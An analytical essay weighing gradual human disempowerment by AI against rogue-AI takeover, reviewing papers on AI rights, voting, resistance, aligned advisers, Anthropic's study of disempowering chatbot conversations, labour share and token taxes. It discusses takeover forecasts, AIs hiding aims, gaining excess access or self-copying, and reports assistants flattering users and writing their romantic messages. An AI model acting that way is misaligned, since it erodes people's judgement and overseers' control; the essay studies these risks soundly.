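Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people and AIs could gain from trade long after AIs become better at every task. In an online discussion of the paper, Salib explained that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job. He imagined an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has limited computing power. It could use a chip to run a robot that maintains its servers, but it would then find fewer primes. It might prefer to have people do the maintenance, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine that it could invent with little computing power.

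Suppose this AI can service ten servers with an hour of computing worth $50 to it, while a person can service one in an hour. Each server takes $5 of computing, so the AI gains by hiring the person at any hourly wage below $5. If cheaper chips then reduce the value of that hour of computing to $5, the AI will pay at most 50 cents, even though the person works as well as before. A commenter called Seth raised this problem with Salib. Standard theory assumes a roughly fixed or slowly growing number of workers, but anyone with the hardware can create more AI workers on demand. As a comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* puts it, comparative advantage may guarantee that people have work, but not that they earn enough to live on.

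Salib conceded that there are "no guarantees". Much depends on which resource AIs run short of, and he wrote that people might be doomed if the cheapest way to get more of it were to cover the Earth in solar panels. Salib follows an argument by the economics blogger Noah Smith, who also stressed in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that such jobs are possible, not certain. *What will remain for people to do* adds two kinds of work that do not depend on undercutting machines: services that customers prefer to get from a human, and decisions that people think require human moral judgement. But the customers for such services would mostly be other people, who would need an income to pay for them.

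In Salib's hopeful scenario, humans resemble South Korea trading with the United States. AIs own almost everything, so humans are disempowered relative to them, but the economy is so large that people's small share makes them very rich by today's standards. This objection is a reason to doubt that people must become destitute, provided that land and energy stay affordable, but Salib accepts the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

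Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, mainly to prevent violent conflict. In their model, a successful attack is worth 5,000 once, while each side gains 3 per round from honest trade, so trade is worth more after 1,667 rounds. They say that if future gains were discounted, trade would generally just need more rounds to overtake an attack. But if each side valued every round even 0.1% less than the one before, trade could never be worth more than 3,000. The proposal could also hasten gradual disempowerment, because property rights for AIs would remove the legal obstacle to Millidge's leak.

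### Would votes or resistance stop it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose companies that AIs run but identifiable humans own. They respond to this worry by arguing that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money. People would still elect representatives, who could ban AI from critical sectors or let a company grow only if it had proved trustworthy.

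Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue too, but to matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and how to interpret existing ones. Citizens might find the results too complex to criticise, and officials would need their cooperation less.

Arbel and colleagues list what voters could demand, without explaining why a government that no longer needed them would comply. Kulveit and colleagues describe how votes could lose their force, but not how much a government must depend on its citizens for democracy to survive. Votes are a safeguard while governments still need people, so the objection is more convincing for the near future than for a fully automated state.

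Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would get that far so smoothly. He objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress, a fairly uniform spread of AI across countries, feedback loops that only make matters worse, and little resistance from people. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Today's displaced workers are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, so its effects may vary between them.

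People can also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could similarly cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, and that this could redirect or stop its development. He calls this a "social singularity". If he is right, predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

The criticism is a good objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do not explain when resistance would succeed, and they list the point at which human influence becomes "critically compromised" among the questions for research. But they do consider resistance and differences between countries. They expect AI to weaken strikes and protests, and they warn that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most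 influence. Their argument also doesn't depend on smooth progress, because a pause would only delay the outcome, and preventing it would require a lasting change of course.

Jedlička's own examples also show that resistance can fail. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he leaves it to future research to specify when each of his mechanisms would prevail. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The timing of that unrest could decide whether it succeeded, because a revolt has a much better chance while armies and power stations still need human staff.

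## Would aligned AI be enough, and how should research effort be divided?

A revolt is most likely to succeed while governments still need people, so it matters how early people see what is happening. Some AI safety researchers expect AI to help with that. If AI systems did what their users wanted, a user could ask where society was heading and, if the answer was bad, what to do about it. The advice might include new ways of coordinating. Christiano has argued similarly that if people with such advisers still ended up miserable or dead, that would be a sign that their AI had not been aligned.

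He also gives a reason to think people could keep most of their influence. People with equally capable aligned AI could copy whatever an unaligned AI did to gain influence. They would still lose some, because they also care about other things. Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1% of the world's resources and spends everything on future influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it. The AI then does about 9% of the spending, so its share might grow from 1% to about 9%. But humans would have this loss only once, and they would keep the other 91%.

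Both arguments assume that aligned AI is about as cheap and capable as unaligned AI. In the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one sceptic doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen in that case, and worried more about a few people using obedient AI to seize power. Another asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that voters were starving. One of Kulveit's coauthors sympathised with much of this, and said they studied gradual disempowerment partly because, like races, it could make a takeover more likely.

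### When every AI obeys its user

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, another coauthor, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that humanity could lose control even if every AI faithfully obeyed the group operating it. Each group can have reason to ask for things that leave all the groups worse off. Suppose each of two companies gains 3 by replacing its staff with AI, whatever the other does, but costs the other company 5 because the dismissed staff stop buying its products. If both do it, each ends up 2 worse off. An honest AI adviser would explain this and still recommend the replacement, because its client gains 3 either way.

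Advice from aligned AI helps here only if the companies can make binding agreements to limit automation. AI may make such agreements easier to write and enforce, which is the most promising part of the optimists' case. But if the companies gain from automation and only the workers they lay off lose, they have no reason to make an agreement.

People also want things that conflict. One participant in the online discussion doubted that an AI built to satisfy unwise people would make them wiser. Someone who prefers to avoid disruption can get that from an obedient AI and still end up badly off. Developers could build AI that pushes people to think harder, but then the AI would be influencing its users, and the developers would have to ensure it did so well. Kulveit doubts that researchers can leave this problem to future AI systems, because an AI that starts to extend a person's conflicting values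 could reach almost any result. He concedes that current systems sometimes handle this surprisingly sensibly.

Duvenaud also expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, since they are unlikely to let citizens have AI that could organise an effective protest. People would then get advice from weaker systems than the ones used by the institutions they deal with.

The optimists argue well against the claim that disempowerment is inevitable. They are less convincing on how people would enforce agreements, which depends more on laws and institutions than on how well any single AI behaves.

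### Would people act together?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing public opinion and the law. Events in November 2026 give this doubt some support. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Ten days later, Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",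 according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The absence of the United States and China matters because signatories that held back could lose business to American and Chinese companies. Still, rival companies agreed on something, and one declaration and one speech are weak evidence of how governments would act after mass job losses.

The content of the agreement may be more informative. An AI that breaks into a company's network causes an incident that others can be warned about, but there is no such incident when a board stops overruling its software. If people find it easier to act together against rogue AI than against a slow loss of influence, the case for leaving the slower problem until later is weaker.

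### Is it happening already?

Anthropic has data on whether people are handing their decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the risk that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or let the AI take decisions that depended on their values. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this study and the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

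Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,140. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, the AI wrote the user's romantic messages word for word and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

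Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, especially from mid-2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the AI, its users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did others. Approval was also above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values. An AI can therefore please its users while leaving them less able to judge their situation,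 which is a problem for the view that satisfying users is enough.

But these patterns differ from a loss of influence across society. Someone who misjudges a partner on a chatbot's advice still has a vote, a job and savings, and a worker whose labour nobody needs any more may understand that clearly. Even a tenfold rise in Anthropic's figures would not show that people were losing control of the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these patterns could still lead to a wider loss of influence, because people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the work of these human-AI teams reflected the AI's values more than the person's, the economy could drift away from human values before AI had replaced anyone.

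In the economy, the obvious measure to watch is labour's share of income. US employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This figure can't be compared directly with the stable labour share of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it leaves out what self-employed people earn by working and is a share of all income, including what governments collect in taxes on production.

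Suppose a country's income is 100. Employees receive 50, self-employed people earn 6 through their own work, and 7 goes to taxes on production. Employees' share is 50%. If economists count the 6 as labour income and subtract those taxes from total income, labour's share is 56/93, or about 60%.

It is also unclear how much of the fall AI caused. US workers' share was already dropping in the 2000s, long before generative AI, and profits can grow faster than pay even if machines replace no one. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would need to show that workers' share fell most in the companies or industries that adopted AI most. IBTimes UK's *MIT Report Finds That AI Isn't Killing Jobs, It's Reorganizing Them* describes an analysis of US labour-market data that found no strong evidence that AI had caused widespread unemployment, although entry-level jobs had suffered. The record low is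 consistent with relative disempowerment but is not yet good evidence of it.

Evidence from inside companies is mixed too. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, April 2026) reports on interviews at more than 20 companies, mainly in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Employees who used AI were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Lawyers, for example, reviewed clauses that software had found, and some customer service staff monitored a bot's conversations. Some tools let novices do expert work, while others required at least as much expertise as before.

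Companies used similar tools in very different ways, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of choice over what happens to jobs. This is evidence against the idea that competition leaves them no choice. But the study covered only the early stages of adoption, and competition can hurt slow adopters only once the productivity gains are large. One manufacturer had stopped looking at those gains because they were too hard to measure.

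Supervision also keeps people in control only if the supervisors pay attention. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests for approval make people less attentive, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills supervisors need. Counting the humans who approve an AI's decisions would therefore be a poor way to measure human influence.

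### What researchers could work on

Kulveit and colleagues propose research on how to measure influence, limit AI's share of it, strengthen people's share, and align whole systems. To measure influence, they want to track AI's part in economic output, major corporate decisions, culture and lawmaking. One project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, is meant to track how much control people are losing. Another would train language models only on text from before a date such as 1950 and test how well they predict later events. The results would show people how far to trust AI forecasts of a policy's effects.

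Taxes could be one way to limit AI's influence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them. Cloud companies would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself.

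The purpose is to replace taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood (2025) for the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of the economy:

labour share / (1 + ε × labour share).

Here ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of the economy when labour's share is 60%, but under 10% when labour's share is 10%.

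However, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then seem to owe no tax for doing so, although one aim of the tax is to stop favouring machines over workers. The proposal also does not solve the problem of models that people run on their own computers. A state that relies on AI taxes has less reason to serve its citizens, so Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before that reason disappears.

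To strengthen people's influence, researchers could develop AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can still compete with other AI. They could start from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, who wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. For each prompt, a preference model, which scores answers during training, chose the best of up to 32 answers. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that were disempowering. Researchers could train a preference model to favour answers that help people decide for themselves, then test whether users would choose the resulting assistant over a more flattering one.

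Work on whole systems, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment", is the least developed. Researchers could begin by simulating how companies, workers and governments react to one another, a method that Irwin and colleagues want to use to study token taxes. These simulations could help identify conditions under which a government keeps responding to citizens after wages collapse. The results would depend heavily on assumptions about how governments behave, so researchers would need historians and political scientists to check them.

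Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI could reduce its benefits, encourage evasion, and work poorly without international coordination.

### Choosing between the two problems

80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely gradual disempowerment is, but thinks some people should probably focus on it. One reason to doubt that it deserves attention is that the outcome might not be bad. In a comment on the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, since few people regret the aristocracy's decline during the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who could enjoy what they gained, while humanity might lose it to systems with no conscious experience. 80,000 Hours counts that outcome among the worst possibilities.

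Gradual disempowerment is the more neglected problem. 80,000 Hours calls its profile of the problem "exploratory" and suggests four organisations where people might do relevant research. But attention is growing, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) brought the issue to a mainstream audience.

The main weakness in the case for studying gradual disempowerment is that the problem may not be tractable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the danger seriously but finds all the known options for addressing it horrible. This is a reason not to spend heavily on any one remedy now, but a weaker reason not to do research, because so few people have looked for better remedies.

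Andrew Critch, a coauthor of *ARCHES* and *TASRA*, has focused his career on gradual disempowerment. His company, Encultured AI, moved into health technology and now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of him. It collects patients' records, researches their questions and prepares them for appointments. He explained in 2024 that industries such as health care and farming have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He wants these industries to stay strong enough to defend human interests against industries that serve only machines.

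That year he gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, most likely by 2030, and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% chance that people would gradually cede the Earth to AI, most likely in the 2030s, and that the last of them would die in the 2040s. That left a 15% chance of survival. These are personal judgements, but they show how much the choice of research problem depends on what happens after a takeover has been avoided.

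On Critch's numbers, if humanity avoids takeover, it still has a 77% chance (50/65) of succumbing to the slower danger. Reducing the takeover risk by a tenth would therefore raise the chance of survival by only 0.8 percentage points, while reducing the slower risk by a tenth would raise it by 5 points. The priorities would reverse if the slower danger were only 5% for a humanity that had avoided takeover. Reducing the takeover risk by a tenth would then raise the chance of survival by 3.3 points, compared with 0.3 for the same reduction in the slower risk.

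Critch's remedy is open to doubt even if his forecast is right. One reader asked how people would protect their industries once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that people must keep some economic or political power to survive. His plan therefore has to succeed before people lose that power.

Many researchers may be able to choose what to work on based on their skills. People who can test models or secure computer systems will probably achieve more on rogue AI, while those who understand taxation, labour markets or the collapse of democracies will probably achieve more on gradual disempowerment.

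New evidence should also change people's minds about which risks to study. The case for work on rogue AI would be stronger if models hid their aims or acquired access that their tasks did not require. Gradual disempowerment would deserve more attention if labour's share of income fell fastest where companies adopted AI, or if governments that relied less on taxing wages began to ignore voters. But such evidence could arrive after people had lost much of their power to respond, so some researchers need to start before it is conclusive.

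Some projects would help with both problems. Better preference models could make assistants less flattering and make it harder for a deceptive system to win approval. Studies of how long supervisors stay alert would be useful whether the AI they watch is hostile or merely trusted too much. If cloud companies kept reliable records of who was running AI and how much, governments could use those records to collect a token tax and to look for a system running copies of itself without permission.
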